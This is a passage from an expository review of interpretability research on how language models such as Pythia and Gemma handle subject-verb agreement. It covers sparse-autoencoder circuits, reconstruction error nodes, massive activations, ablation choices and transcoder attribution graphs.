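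### What the labels are worth

The researchers labelled the features themselves, knowing which task the circuit performed. They based the labels on how each feature behaved in ordinary text, which is better than relying on the agreement sentences alone, but they warn that labels may vary across annotators and tasks.

The outside raters who scored Pythia's features and neurons for interpretability saw the tokens on which a unit was most active, the tokens whose probabilities changed most when the researchers ablated it, and a series of example texts. They wrote a description and then gave a score. The average scores were:

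| Units | Features | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 52.8 | 32.6 |
| Top 30 for agreement across a relative clause | 62.3 | 30.2 |
| Top 30 for predicting a profession from a biography | 81.5 | 36.0 |

The agreement features scored higher than random ones but 19 points lower than the features from the biography task, perhaps because of the raters' preference for topics over grammar. These scores are weak evidence for the labels in the circuit, because a rater who saw a clear pattern could give a high score even if their description didn't match the researchers' label. The 30 agreement features are also fewer than half of the 69 in the labelled Pythia circuit, and Gemma's agreement features had no comparable test.

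Some labels fit the example badly. In the diagram that Marks and colleagues annotated, the features at the subject noun include "objects", "plural noun objects" and "inanimate plural nouns", although *girls* is a subject and refers to people. A feature that helps here despite such a label probably responds to a broader range of plural nouns than the label describes.

A feature labeled "plural subjects" at the same position needs similar caution. At *girls*, the model has processed only *The girls*, so the feature cannot depend on the noun's verb. It might represent a prediction that *girls* will be a subject, or it might equally represent a plural noun at the start of a sentence. The templates cannot separate the two because the main subject is always the second word.

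### One circuit for clauses and phrases

In both models, the circuits for agreement across a relative clause and across a prepositional phrase share more than 85 percent of their features. Linguists treat *that the teacher sees* and *near the teacher* as different structures, since only the first has a subject and a verb. Marks and colleagues conclude that the models handle the two mostly the same way. If the label "prepositions and relative pronouns" is accurate, the relevant category is something like "the start of a noun modifier", which is broader than the relative clause.

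The 85 percent overlap does not establish this on its own. Of the 69 features in the Pythia circuit, 64 are at the subject or the last word, where they detect number or promote verb forms. Two circuits that shared those 64 but none of the five features at *that* would still overlap by 93 percent. Many of the same features detect both prepositions and relative clauses, which is more relevant, but Marks and colleagues do not give a separate percentage for these.

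The overlap is harder to interpret in Gemma because the two circuits used different node thresholds. The threshold was 0.073 for the relative-clause circuit and 0.5 for the prepositional one, so the second circuit contains only nodes with much stronger effects. If, hypothetically, one circuit had 150 features, the other had 40, and they shared 35, the shared features would be 88 percent of the smaller circuit but 23 percent of the larger one. Marks and colleagues do not specify which circuit their percentage refers to. This is less of a concern for Pythia, because both circuits used a threshold of 0.1.

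The circuits for simple agreement and for agreement within a relative clause overlap less with these two, although they contain many of the same number detectors and verb-form features. This agrees with Finlayson and colleagues' earlier finding that GPT-2 has a separate mechanism for adjacent subjects and verbs. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) later re-analyzed Pythia-70M in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* and likewise found a feature that promotes plural verbs only when other words separate the subject and verb.

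Part of the difference comes from the sentences and thresholds being compared. When the subject is the last word before the verb, the model has no modifier to detect and does not need to move the subject's number to another word. For Pythia, Marks and colleagues also used a threshold of 0.2 for these two types instead of 0.1, which alone removes some features that the circuits might otherwise share.

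Yao and colleagues tested the idea of a shared mechanism more directly, in Pythia-1B. They built a circuit of 18 neurons and one attention head using only sentences with prepositional phrases, then tried it on other structures. Their main measure, sufficiency, is how far the model's verb preference moves towards its preference for the partner sentence when they replace only the circuit's values with those from the partner sentence. Sufficiency was 83 percent for new prepositional sentences, 80 percent for relative clauses like *that the doctor liked*, 89 percent for clauses like *that liked the doctor*, and 78 percent for sentences without a modifier.

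They also transplanted the circuit's values between structures. When they gave a prepositional sentence the values from a relative-clause sentence whose subject had the opposite number, the model's verb preference moved at least 95 percent of the way to the other verb form. Values from a simple sentence moved it only 59 percent of the way. The number signal in Pythia-1B therefore seems to be interchangeable between relative clauses and prepositional phrases. The tests are limited because their relative clauses contained only singular distractors.

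The mechanism does not work for every sentence with a modifier. When Yao and colleagues added an adverb before the verb, as in *The guard near the doctors often*, sufficiency fell from 83 to 42 percent. They suggest that the last part of the circuit may work only directly after a noun phrase. This would fit the "end of plural NPs" labels in Pythia-70M, since the adverb comes after the phrase has ended.

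Language models may commonly use broad categories to process grammar. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues located the units most responsive to 67 grammatical phenomena in seven models. The units that subject-verb agreement relied on overlapped with those for other kinds of agreement, such as between a determiner and its noun (*this girl*, *these girls*).

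The models may still distinguish relative clauses from prepositional phrases. Choosing between *has* and *have* does not require this distinction, because the nouns inside the modifier can be ignored in both structures. The distinction matters a great deal for predicting the word after *that* or *near*, because a verb can directly follow *that* in a relative clause but not *near*. Features that separate the two structures could be important for that prediction and still be absent from an agreement circuit.

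The category could also be narrower than "a modifier has begun". Every relative clause in these templates begins with *that*, so a feature that responds to a list of words such as *that*, *near* and *behind* after a noun would behave the same way. Two kinds of sentences would help distinguish a word list from a structural category. In *The girls the teacher sees*, a relative clause begins without *that*, so a structural detector should respond and a word detector should not. In *The girls said that the teacher sees*, *that* is present but does not begin a modifier, so the predictions are reversed.

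## Reconstruction errors in the agreement circuits

Seventeen of the 86 nodes in Pythia's labelled circuit for agreement across a relative clause are error nodes, which contain the parts of the model's activations that the SAEs failed to reconstruct. Researchers can measure how strongly an error node affects the verb, but have no direct way to tell what it represents.

### What an error node contains

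A feature node is a single number, the strength of one fixed direction, so a researcher can collect the tokens on which the feature is strong and look for a pattern. An error node is a vector that can point in a different direction on every token, so it has no single strength to sort the tokens by. Marks and colleagues label error nodes only by their position in the circuit or by the features around them. An error node at *that* can therefore appear beside the boundary detectors even though nobody has seen it respond to boundaries.

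The estimated effect of an error node adds up the effects of all its coordinates:

> IE(ε) ≈ Σ_j (∂m/∂ε_j) · (ε_j,patch − ε_j,clean)

This sum can hide large effects that largely cancel. For example, a hypothetical error might contain one component that moves m by +0.6 and another that moves it by −0.5. The node's total effect would be 0.1, which barely reaches the threshold. If two separate features had these effects, both would enter the circuit, one as helpful and one as harmful.

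Every error node, like every feature in the circuit, must vary with the subject's number, because otherwise its effect would be zero. So even the errors at *sees*, which is the same word in both sentences, carry number information that attention has brought from earlier words.

An error can carry number information even if the dictionary has a good plural feature. Because the L1 penalty makes active features too weak, the SAE might reconstruct a plural component of 3.0 as 2.7, which leaves 0.3 in the error along the plural direction. The error may also contain number-related directions that the dictionary never learned. The indirect effect is a single number, so it can't distinguish these cases.

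### Circuits without their errors

Marks and colleagues included the errors in the circuit, so it describes Pythia itself and shows at which words and layers the errors matter. If they had used only the reconstructions, they would have been studying a different network, one that runs on approximations of Pythia's activations, and even a fully labelled circuit in that network might not describe Pythia. Including the errors also lets researchers measure their effect in the same units as the effects of features, and remove them to see how much of the behaviour disappears.

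When Marks and colleagues removed all error nodes, faithfulness fell severely, and the best score the circuits could reach was much lower. Removing only the errors in the attention and MLP outputs caused a smaller loss, so most of the damage comes from removing the residual stream errors.

The structure of a transformer makes this plausible. An error in an attention or MLP output affects only one addition to the residual stream, whereas the stream carries everything earlier layers wrote. Setting the residual dictionary's error to an average removes any information about grammatical number that the dictionary fails to capture, and the same happens again at the next layer.

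Kutsyk, Hua and colleagues, in *What is the functional role of SAE errors*, found the same order of damage in Gemma-2-2B and then examined the residual errors more closely. They present their results as preliminary. The most influential errors were at the last word of the relative clause. Mean-ablating the errors at that word in every layer except the last two reduced faithfulness to 0.13.

They had noticed that error nodes in successive layers were strongly linked, and that the chain led to a "plural subject" feature in layer 18. They hypothesised that these errors contain unfinished steps in computing that feature, spread over several layers so that no single-layer SAE captures them. If so, setting the finished feature back to its normal value should repair the damage.

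Restoring that one feature was not enough, but restoring about 25 features in layers 18 and 19 raised faithfulness to roughly 0.8. Restoring features in layers 16 and 17 had little effect. Much of the number information in the errors therefore seems to eventually reach labelled features. However, Kutsyk and colleagues acknowledge that the restored features themselves contain the subject's number, so restoring them might repair the verb even if the errors normally influence it by another route. They also consider two other explanations, that the errors contain ordinary features missing from the dictionary, or that the errors contain older, redundant versions of features in it.

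However, the completeness scores showed that the reconstruction errors cannot produce the right verb without a few key features, so the errors are not a second, hidden circuit.

### Why 90 percent of the variance is not 90 percent of the behaviour

The severe loss may seem surprising, because the Pythia-70M dictionaries rebuild activations fairly accurately. Marks and colleagues report these figures for the 19 dictionaries:

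| Dictionaries | Variance explained | Rise in loss | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 96% | 0.17 | 98% |
| Attention outputs, six layers | 83–92% | 0.01–0.05 | 93–99% |
| MLP outputs, six layers | 85–99% | 0.06–0.15 | 88–99% |
| Residual stream, six layers | 85–96% | 0.24–0.58 | 92–97% |

*Variance explained* is one minus the variance of the error divided by the variance of the activation. *Loss* is the average −log P of the actual next token. The third column shows how much the loss rises when reconstructions replace the activations at one place in the model, and the last column compares this rise with the rise caused by setting those activations to zero.

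The dictionary for the layer 2 MLP explains the most variance of any dictionary, 99 percent, but recovers the smallest share of the loss, 88 percent. The dictionary for the layer 4 attention output explains the least variance, 83 percent, but recovers 95 percent of the loss.

Variance explained weights each direction by how much the activations vary along it, which may differ from how strongly the rest of the model responds to it. Suppose, hypothetically, that 95 percent of the variance at *sees* concerns the topic of the text and 5 percent concerns the subject's number. An SAE that reconstructed the topic perfectly but missed number entirely would explain 95 percent of the variance without explaining agreement at all.

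The loss figures reflect behaviour more directly, but the percentages make the reconstruction look better than it is. In layer 3 of the residual stream, the SAE recovers 95 percent of the loss but still raises it by 0.58, which typically reduces the probability of the correct next token to about 56 percent of its former value. The percentage is high because the baseline is setting the whole residual stream to zero. That raises the loss by about 12, judging from the two figures together.

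These figures differ from the circuit scores in two more ways. Each figure comes from inserting a single dictionary, whereas removing all errors from a circuit affects many places at once. The figures are also averages over every token of ordinary text, and very few of those tokens are verbs that must agree across a relative clause. A dictionary could do well on the average token and badly on these verbs, or the reverse.

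### What is known about the errors

*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) recounts a 2024 experiment by Gurnee that compared SAE reconstruction errors with random noise. Replacing activations with their SAE reconstructions increased the loss more than random changes of the same size did, and Gurnee called the errors pathological. A model can tolerate small random changes to its activations, so the errors might have done little harm if they were random noise.

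Two later studies, by Heimersheim and Mendel and by Lee and Heimersheim, instead used random changes along the difference between two real activations, and the gap disappeared. The model probably hardly uses a completely random direction, whereas the difference between two real activations involves properties that the model represents. SAE errors therefore don't look unusually harmful, but they seem to affect the model about as much as a change in meaningful content would, which fits with error nodes that carry the subject's number.

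Engels and colleagues asked how much of an error can be predicted from the activation itself. They studied published SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 and fitted the best linear map B from activation to error, which splits the error into two parts:

> ε(x) = Bx + the nonlinear remainder

A linear function of the activation explained between 15 and 72 percent of the variation in the error vector, depending on the SAE. The size of the error was easier to predict, with a linear function explaining 70 to 95 percent of its variation for most SAEs.

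Features missing from a dictionary should appear in the linear part of the error. If a dictionary had no plural direction, the error would contain that direction whenever the activation did, and a linear map could recover it. Consistent with this, the linear part shrinks as dictionaries get larger. In the middle layers of both Gemma models, however, the nonlinear part stayed roughly constant as the dictionaries grew, as long as the number of active features per token stayed the same. It fell when more features could be active at once.

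When Engels and colleagues trained new SAEs on the two parts separately, the nonlinear part was harder to reconstruct and its features were less interpretable. Both parts raised the model's loss in proportion to their size. The tokens that larger dictionaries reconstructed poorly were mostly the same as those for smaller ones.

This suggests that a larger dictionary would shrink the error nodes for agreement but probably not eliminate them. How much it would help depends on which part of the error contains the number information, and Kutsyk and colleagues did not ablate the two parts separately. If the damage came only from removing the nonlinear part, the reason might simply be that later layers receive slightly distorted activations and fail to compute their features. Kutsyk and colleagues object that patching an error node from the partner sentence makes the partner's verb more likely.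 A general distortion would not easily explain an effect in that specific direction.

### Massive activations and the features that look important

A property unrelated to grammar can account for most of an activation's variance. In many models, a few coordinates take enormous values on a few tokens, often the first token of the text. These *massive activations* are largely independent of the text's content, and attention heads attend to the tokens that carry them when no other token is useful. Delisle and Tan (2026) studied how they affect SAEs in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, which includes a test on subject-verb agreement.

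They trained SAEs on the middle layers of ten models. In these layers, 70 to 99.9 percent of the variance was along a single direction, the first principal component or PC1 (the direction along which activations vary most). The SAEs rebuilt PC1 almost perfectly, which made the overall scores look better than they were. If w is PC1's share of the variance, the unexplained shares are related by

> unexplained overall = w × unexplained along PC1 + (1 − w) × unexplained elsewhere

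For Pythia-70M, w was 82 percent, and the SAE left only 2.0 percent of the total variance unexplained. Nearly all of that was outside PC1, where the SAE failed to explain 11.3 percent of the variance. For Gemma-2-2B, the SAE left 4.7 percent of the total variance and 20.8 percent of the variance outside PC1 unexplained. The gap was largest for Qwen-2.5-7B, whose SAE left only 0.04 percent of the total variance unexplained but 33 percent of the variance outside PC1.

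These numbers come from Delisle and Tan's own TopK dictionaries, so they don't apply directly to the agreement circuits. For the published Gemma Scope dictionaries, which Marks and colleagues used for Gemma-2-2B, the overall figure was only slightly misleading.

#### Many ways to rebuild one direction

PC1 also affects which features seem important. An SAE can represent it with one feature that points exactly along it, but it can equally well use several that point partly elsewhere. Let p be the PC1 direction, q any direction at right angles to it, and a the amount of PC1 in the activation. Two features can share the work:

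> v₁ = cos θ · p + sin θ · q
>
> v₂ = cos θ · p − sin θ · q

If both features have strength a / (2 cos θ), their q parts cancel and the sum is exactly a · p. With θ = 60°, each feature has strength a. Ablating v₁ then removes half of the reconstruction's PC1 component and leaves −0.87a in direction q, where the original activation was zero. This large error makes v₁ look important, although most of it comes from the other feature's q part, which v₁ no longer cancels.

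Because q can be any direction at right angles to p, a second training run may produce a completely different pair. Delisle and Tan trained the same SAE several times from different random starting points. In the most affected models, an average of 47 of the 50 most damaging features had no counterpart in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 features picked at random.

They tried two remedies. The first leaves the SAE unchanged and excludes from the ranking any feature that points even slightly along PC1. The second, which they call *bypass*, removes PC1 from the activations before training and adds it back to the reconstruction afterwards. With either remedy, most of the top 50 features recurred from run to run.

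#### The agreement test

Delisle and Tan then asked whether the corrected rankings contain features that control agreement. They built 32,000 prompts from ten sentence templates, 40 subject nouns and 20 distractor nouns, using each noun in both singular and plural form. They paired each prompt with a *donor*, in which the subject had the other number and the correct verb therefore switched between *is* and *are*, and a *control*, in which only the distractor had the other number and the correct verb stayed the same.

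For each model they compared four sets of 50 features: the top 50 of the standard SAE, the top 50 after excluding features along PC1, the top 50 of the bypass SAE, and a random set. The rankings came from ordinary Wikipedia text, not from agreement sentences. From each set they chose, on separate examples, the five features that moved the model's preference most towards the donor's verb. They then copied the strengths of these five features into the original prompt:

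> x ← x + λ Σ_i [f_i(donor) − f_i(original)] v_i

With λ = 1 this gives the five features exactly their donor values. An edit succeeded if copying from the donor switched the preferred verb and copying from the control did not. Delisle and Tan scored the edits on 264 or 512 test prompts per model, which used templates and words that had played no part in choosing the features. The success rates, averaged over three training runs, were:

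| Model | Standard top 50 | PC1 features excluded | Bypass top 50 | Random 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0% | 9.0% | 7.1% | 0% |
| Pythia-160M | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0% | 31.9% | 37.5% | 0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0% | 4.2% | 2.0% | 0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 64.8% | 64.8% | 64.1% | 0% |

In GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen, the standard ranking was no better than a random choice. The same SAE contained features that could switch the verb, but they ranked below the top 50. In Gemma-2-2B, where PC1 is less dominant, the standard ranking already included such features in the top 50. The control edits left the verb unchanged on at least 98 percent of prompts in every model, so the successful edits did not work by making the model sensitive to any noun's number.

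The correction does not explain why Pythia-160M is an exception. No set switched any verb in this model, even when Delisle and Tan doubled the size of the edit. They edited only the final token in this model but all tokens in the others, so the comparison is less direct.

In Pythia-1.4B, editing one feature from the PC1-excluded ranking gave a success rate of 31.8 percent, and editing five raised it only to 31.9 percent. Replacing the chosen features with their closest counterparts from another training run gave the same result, so these features are not specific to one run.

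Doubling the edit (λ = 2) raised the success rate for the PC1-excluded ranking to 49 percent in GPT-2, 73 percent in Pythia-1.4B, 47 percent in Qwen and 79 percent in Gemma. The edits change only the five chosen features, leaving the reconstruction error and all other features as they were. Any information these carry about the original subject still pushes the model toward the original verb, which may be why copying the exact donor values often failed. The experiment does not show how much of this effect comes from the reconstruction error.

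The agreement circuits of Marks and colleagues are less exposed to this problem than the standard rankings in the table. Marks and colleagues rank features by their effect on the choice between two verb forms rather than by general damage. Their Pythia dictionaries also use the L1 penalty, which favours features that point directly along PC1 because these need less total strength. In Delisle and Tan's comparison, 95 to 100 percent of the top 50 features of L1 dictionaries recurred.

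When Delisle and Tan ranked the features of Gemma's TopK SAE by integrated gradients on ordinary text, only 34 percent of the top 50 recurred, compared with 58 percent of the whole dictionary. Their version of integrated gradients measures features against zero and sums their absolute effects, unlike the paired version used to find the agreement circuits. The result is still a reason to check whether the features in Gemma's circuit would recur in a newly trained dictionary.

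### How the choice of ablation changes the score

To calculate a circuit's faithfulness, such as the 0.21 above, or the share of the behaviour that the errors account for, researchers must decide what replaces the removed nodes. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested how much such choices matter. They did not study agreement. Their main example was a well-known GPT-2 circuit for choosing between two names, as in *When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for*, where the next word should be *Mary*.

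The original researchers had reported that this circuit recovers 87 percent of the model's preference. Miller and colleagues varied one choice at a time:

- Ablating edges instead of whole nodes gave substantially higher scores.
- Replacing activations with values from another sentence, instead of an average, gave lower ones.
- Ablating at every token position, instead of only where the circuit excludes a component, also lowered the score.
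- Computing the average from more sentences raised it.

Some combinations gave scores above 100 percent and others gave scores below zero, for the same circuit in the same model.

They argue that the task a circuit must perform depends on the type of ablation, and they illustrate this with a tiny transformer whose algorithm is known because its designers compiled it from a program. One of its edges carries only token positions, which are the same for every input. Replacing the edge's values with those from another input therefore changes nothing, and the edge does not belong in the circuit. But if the ablation replaces them with zeros, the position information is lost, so the edge becomes essential.

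Likewise, a circuit for the agreement templates needs no detector for *that* when the nodes outside it are set to their average values, but it would need one if they were set to zero. Using values from the partner sentence would make the test harder in another way, because those nodes would then push the model towards the wrong verb. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal Ablation For Interpretability*, proposed another kind of replacement, which they found better at identifying the components that matter for recalling facts.

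The apparent importance of error nodes also depends on how they are ablated, so the share of agreement that depends on them has no single value. When Kutsyk and colleagues ablated Gemma's residual errors and restored later features, setting the errors to zero left faithfulness higher than setting them to their averages. They found this puzzling because zeros should disturb the model more. When they ablated the errors in a few adjacent layers without restoring anything, zeros did more damage than averages, as expected.

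The faithfulness score also depends on the order of averaging. Marks and colleagues averaged m over all sentences before computing one score, while Kutsyk and colleagues computed a score for each sentence and averaged those. When the full model gives the right verb barely more probability than the wrong one, the denominator m(M) − m(∅) is close to zero and the sentence's score can be very large. A Gemma circuit of about 1,000 nodes had an average score of 0.83 on all 50,538 sentences. On the 16,433 sentences where the model gave the right verb a much higher probability, with m above 4, the average was 0.53.

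Averaging m first gives these uncertain sentences much less influence, so the drop does not show that the published scores are too high. But the individual scores also showed that the circuit worked well on about half of the clear sentences and failed almost completely on the other half, a pattern that a single score cannot reveal.

Similar failures occur in circuits for other tasks. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) searched for the inputs on which three published circuits differed most from the full model. Two of the circuits, including the one for names, failed on ordinary inputs from their own task. With a score of 0.21, the labelled agreement circuits might likewise carry most of the preference in some sentences and almost none in others, or they might carry about a fifth of it in every sentence.

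## Transcoders and attribution graphs applied to grammatical dependencies

The links between features are the least tested part of the agreement circuits that Marks and colleagues found. Many of these links run through MLP layers, and an SAE describes the activations on either side of an MLP but not the computation inside it. The strength of such a link is measured by a gradient that holds only for the sentence used to compute it. Transcoders replace the MLP with features, so researchers can calculate the links directly and draw them as an *attribution graph* for a single prompt. However, very few published graphs are about grammar, and the basic method doesn't explain how an attention head selects the right noun, which is central to agreement.

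### Features in place of the MLP

Dunefsky and colleagues use a hypothetical feature for Polish surnames to illustrate the problem with gradients. If patching shows that this feature activates a later feature in one sentence, we still don't know whether English surnames would do the same, or whether Polish surnames always do. Likewise, a gradient might link a plural feature at *keys* to a plural-verb feature in one sentence, but we wouldn't know whether the link exists in others.

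Their per-layer transcoder is a wide, sparse copy of one MLP layer:

> z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)
>
> TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec

Here x is the input to the MLP and z lists the feature strengths. Each feature has an *encoder* vector, a row of W_enc, which determines how strongly the feature responds to x, and a *decoder* vector, a column of W_dec, which is the direction the feature adds to the output. Training uses the same kind of loss as an SAE, with the real MLP output as the target.

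For two features at the same token, the direct contribution of an earlier feature s to a later feature t is

> z_s · (d_s · e_t)

where d_s is the decoder of s and e_t is the encoder of t. Only z_s depends on the sentence. The second factor comes from the weights alone, so it is the same for every input.

A similar calculation with token embeddings shows which tokens directly activate a feature. For one early feature in GPT-2 Small, the top tokens were *oglu*, *owsky*, *zyk*, *chenko* and *kowski*, mostly endings of Polish surnames. For an early plural feature, such a list could show, without any test sentences, whether the feature responds to plural nouns in general or only to a few words.

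Transcoder features do not seem harder to interpret than SAE features. Dunefsky and colleagues examined 50 random features of each kind from Pythia-410M without knowing which were which. They found a pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended the idea to cross-layer transcoders (CLTs), whose features also contribute to later MLP outputs:

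> a^ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc^ℓ x^ℓ)
>
> ŷ^ℓ = Σ_{k ≤ ℓ} W_dec^{k→ℓ} a^k

The second line reconstructs the MLP output at layer ℓ from the features of layers 1 to ℓ, so each feature has a separate decoder for every layer it writes to.

This shortens the graphs, because models often strengthen the same signal layer after layer. On the prompt *Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:*, per-layer transcoders produced a path of seven Copenhagen features, while the CLT replaced them with features in layer 1. The plural features at the subject in Pythia-70M are spread over layers 0 to 4, so a CLT might merge many of them too. But the merged graph can hide steps that the model performs. In the Copenhagen case, features for Copenhagen and Denmark seemed to reinforce each other, and the CLT graph did not show this.

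### Making the model linear around one prompt

Simply replacing every MLP with transcoder features changes the model too much. The largest CLT that Ameisen and colleagues trained for an 18-layer model gave the same top prediction as the original on only 50 percent of test prompts. To study a particular prompt, they therefore build a *local replacement model* in three steps:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and record its activations.
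2. Replace each MLP output with the transcoder's reconstruction plus the reconstruction error, which becomes an error node.
3. Freeze the attention patterns, meaning the weights that each head assigns to earlier tokens, at their recorded values. Do the same for the normalisation factors, the numbers by which the model divides the residual stream to rescale it.

By construction, the result has exactly the same output as the original model, however good or bad the features are. The matching output is therefore not evidence that the features describe the model correctly.

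With these values frozen, everything between one feature and the next consists of additions and multiplications by fixed matrices. Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, give the link between two per-layer features as

> A(s → t) = a_s · d_sᵀ J e_t

where a_s is the strength of the source feature. J, the Jacobian of the frozen model, is a matrix that describes how a change at the source's token and layer reaches the target's. It is a sum over all routes between the two places. At each layer, a route either stays in the residual stream, which leaves the signal unchanged, or passes through an attention head. The head multiplies the signal by its attention weight and by a fixed matrix, the *OV matrix*, which determines what the head copies.

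For a CLT, the source has several decoders, so their contributions are added:

> A(s → t) = a_s · Σ_ℓ (d_s^ℓ)ᵀ J_ℓ e_t

The sum covers the layers from the source up to the one before the target. Apart from a constant, all the links into a feature add up exactly to the input that determines the feature's strength. RelP, the method Arora and colleagues use for neurons, relies on a similar linearisation.

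### An invented graph for *The keys to the cabinet*

Suppose a model has to choose between *are* and *is* after *The keys to the cabinet*. A plural-noun feature is active at *keys*, a singular-noun feature is active at *cabinet*, and one attention head connects both to a plural-verb feature at *cabinet*, the last word. The head's attention weights, invented for this example, are 0.6 on *keys* and 0.3 on *cabinet*.

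| Source | Strength | Attention weight | OV matrix and encoder | Contribution to plural-verb feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plural noun at *keys* | 4 | 0.6 | +0.5 | +1.20 |
| Singular noun at *cabinet* | 3 | 0.3 | −0.5 | −0.45 |
| Error node at *keys* | | 0.6 | | +0.35 |
| Total | | | | +1.10 |

The plural-verb feature therefore has a strength of 1.1. If each unit adds 1.5 to the logit of *are* minus the logit of *is*, the feature contributes 1.65. If an error node at *cabinet* contributes another 0.55, the total is 2.2, which makes *are* about nine times as probable as *is*.

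This example uses the difference between the logits for *are* and *is* as its output. The open-source attribution graph library *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) supports this, but by default it traces the most probable next tokens separately. The default is less suitable for agreement because a feature that makes any verb more likely would have a strong link to *are*, even though it doesn't favor *are* over *is*.

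Unlike the circuits of Marks and colleagues, a graph like this can be built from a single sentence, so it could include a detector for the start of a modifier even if that detector's activation doesn't change with the subject's number.

However, the graph contains only active features. If the plural signal works partly by switching off a singular-verb feature, that feature will be missing from the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suggest comparing pairs of prompts to find such features, which for agreement would mean using the partner sentence again.

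### Pruning and scoring

Real graphs are far larger. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, put the usual size for a short factual prompt in Gemma-2-2B at 600 to 5,000 features. Researchers therefore *prune* the graph. The rule of Ameisen and colleagues first takes the absolute value of every link and divides it by the total input to its target, so that the inputs to each node sum to 1. If A is the matrix of these shares, the influence of every node on every other is

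> B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

The first term covers direct links, the second covers routes of two links, and so on. The algorithm ranks nodes by their influence on the output and keeps the top nodes that together account for about 80 percent of the total influence. It then keeps the links that account for about 98 percent of what remains. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of 10 and links by a factor of 500.

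In the invented graph, the plural-verb feature supplies 1.65 of the output's 2.2, a share of 0.75. In absolute value, the plural-noun feature supplies 1.20 of the 2.00 units of input to the plural-verb feature, a share of 0.60, so its influence on the output is 0.75 × 0.60 = 0.45. The same calculation gives 0.17 for the singular feature at *cabinet*. If each noun feature receives input only from its own word, the 80 percent rule keeps the word *keys*, its plural feature and the plural-verb feature. It removes the singular feature at *cabinet*, and a study of attraction would need a higher threshold because that feature is what makes the sentence difficult.

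Two scores measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes:

- The *replacement score* is the share of influence on the output that comes from the input words through features, instead of starting at an error node. In the example it is 0.45 + 0.17 = 0.62.
- The *completeness score* looks at each node's direct inputs and asks what share does not come from errors. It then averages these shares, giving more weight to nodes with more influence on the output. In the example it is 0.84.

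Completeness is more lenient because it counts each explained step, even if the path leads back to an error. On one example prompt, the CLT of Ameisen and colleagues had a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. Per-layer transcoders had nearly the same completeness, 0.78, but a replacement score of only 0.37. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) reports typical values of 0.95 and 0.8 for CLTs of GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B.

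These numbers are not comparable with the faithfulness scores of the agreement circuits. A replacement score is calculated by adding up the absolute values of the links rather than by disabling nodes, so a feature that promotes the wrong verb raises it as much as one that promotes the right verb.

SAE circuits and transcoder graphs also have errors in different places. Most of the damage in the SAE circuits came from removing residual stream errors. A transcoder graph has error nodes only for MLP outputs, because the frozen attention and the residual stream carry everything else exactly. But an error node has no incoming links, so if the plural signal passes through one, the trace back to *keys* ends there.

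Ameisen and colleagues tested their graphs by disabling features in the original model. Over 20 prompts, the graphs' estimates of one feature's influence on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the actual effects. The researchers also made the same changes in the original model and the local replacement model. One layer later, the effects in the two models pointed in similar directions (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew considerably over further layers. The chain from a subject noun to a verb can cross many layers, so an agreement graph should be tested with its own interventions before anyone relies on the whole chain.

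### Published graphs about grammar

Few published attribution graphs deal with agreement. The clearest example is an illustrative graph by Hanna and colleagues for *The keys on the cabinet* in Gemma-2-2B. They sorted its features into labelled groups (*supernodes*) and displayed in detail one feature that appears to be active at the ends of plural noun subjects. This feature resembles the "end of plural NPs" features that Marks and colleagues found with SAEs. A feature of this kind at *cabinet* would carry the number of *keys* instead of that of the nearest noun.

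The agreement graph covers only one sentence, with no matching sentence that has a singular subject. In the paper's two case studies, on state capitals and the choice of output language, Hanna and colleagues changed features and observed the output. They did not report a similar test for the agreement graph.

Other work with transcoders comes close to grammar without studying agreement:

- The main case study of Dunefsky and colleagues is GPT-2 Small's ability to predict a greater number.
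- *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024), another early study that linearises the model with transcoders, includes circuits for brackets, which involve a nested dependency but no words that agree.
- The sample of basic prompts that Ameisen and colleagues published covers facts, analogies, arithmetic and similar skills, but not agreement.
- Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, include prompts that call for a function word, such as *It was a piece*, to compare circuits across languages.

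Draye and colleagues also describe applications of CLTs as limited. Besides Anthropic's original work, they name only the multilingual study and a study of the greater-than task. More agreement graphs may exist on Neuronpedia, a website where anyone can generate, label and share graphs for Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-4B without writing code. However, a saved graph shouldn't be counted as a study unless someone has tested its labels.

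Automation could produce far more graphs, but current tools tend to discard grammar. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) use a language model to describe features and sort them into supernodes. Their instructions call sentence-level grammar "mostly pointless, unless the prompt or output is about it". The prompt for the first of three grouping steps forbids groups for grammatical patterns "under any circumstances". The examples of invalid groups include "say 'is'" and "say a relative clause". The instructions for describing features discourage terms such as "noun phrase".

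Patel and colleagues then labelled graphs for 1,000 Wikipedia excerpts, after filtering out prompts where the model would predict a stop word. Stop words are very common words, usually including *is*, *are*, *has* and *have*, so the filter probably removed many of the best agreement examples. These choices make sense when looking for facts and plans, but they mean we can't infer from the lack of syntax in such a collection whether the model has syntactic features.

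The method of Birardi and Paulo has a similar bias. They check each feature's activity on several related prompts and name it after the words on which it is most active. If that word is an article, a preposition or a form of *be*, the method searches up to seven words away for a word with more content and uses that word in the name. A feature that marks the start of a modifier at *to* could therefore get the label "keys" or "cabinet".

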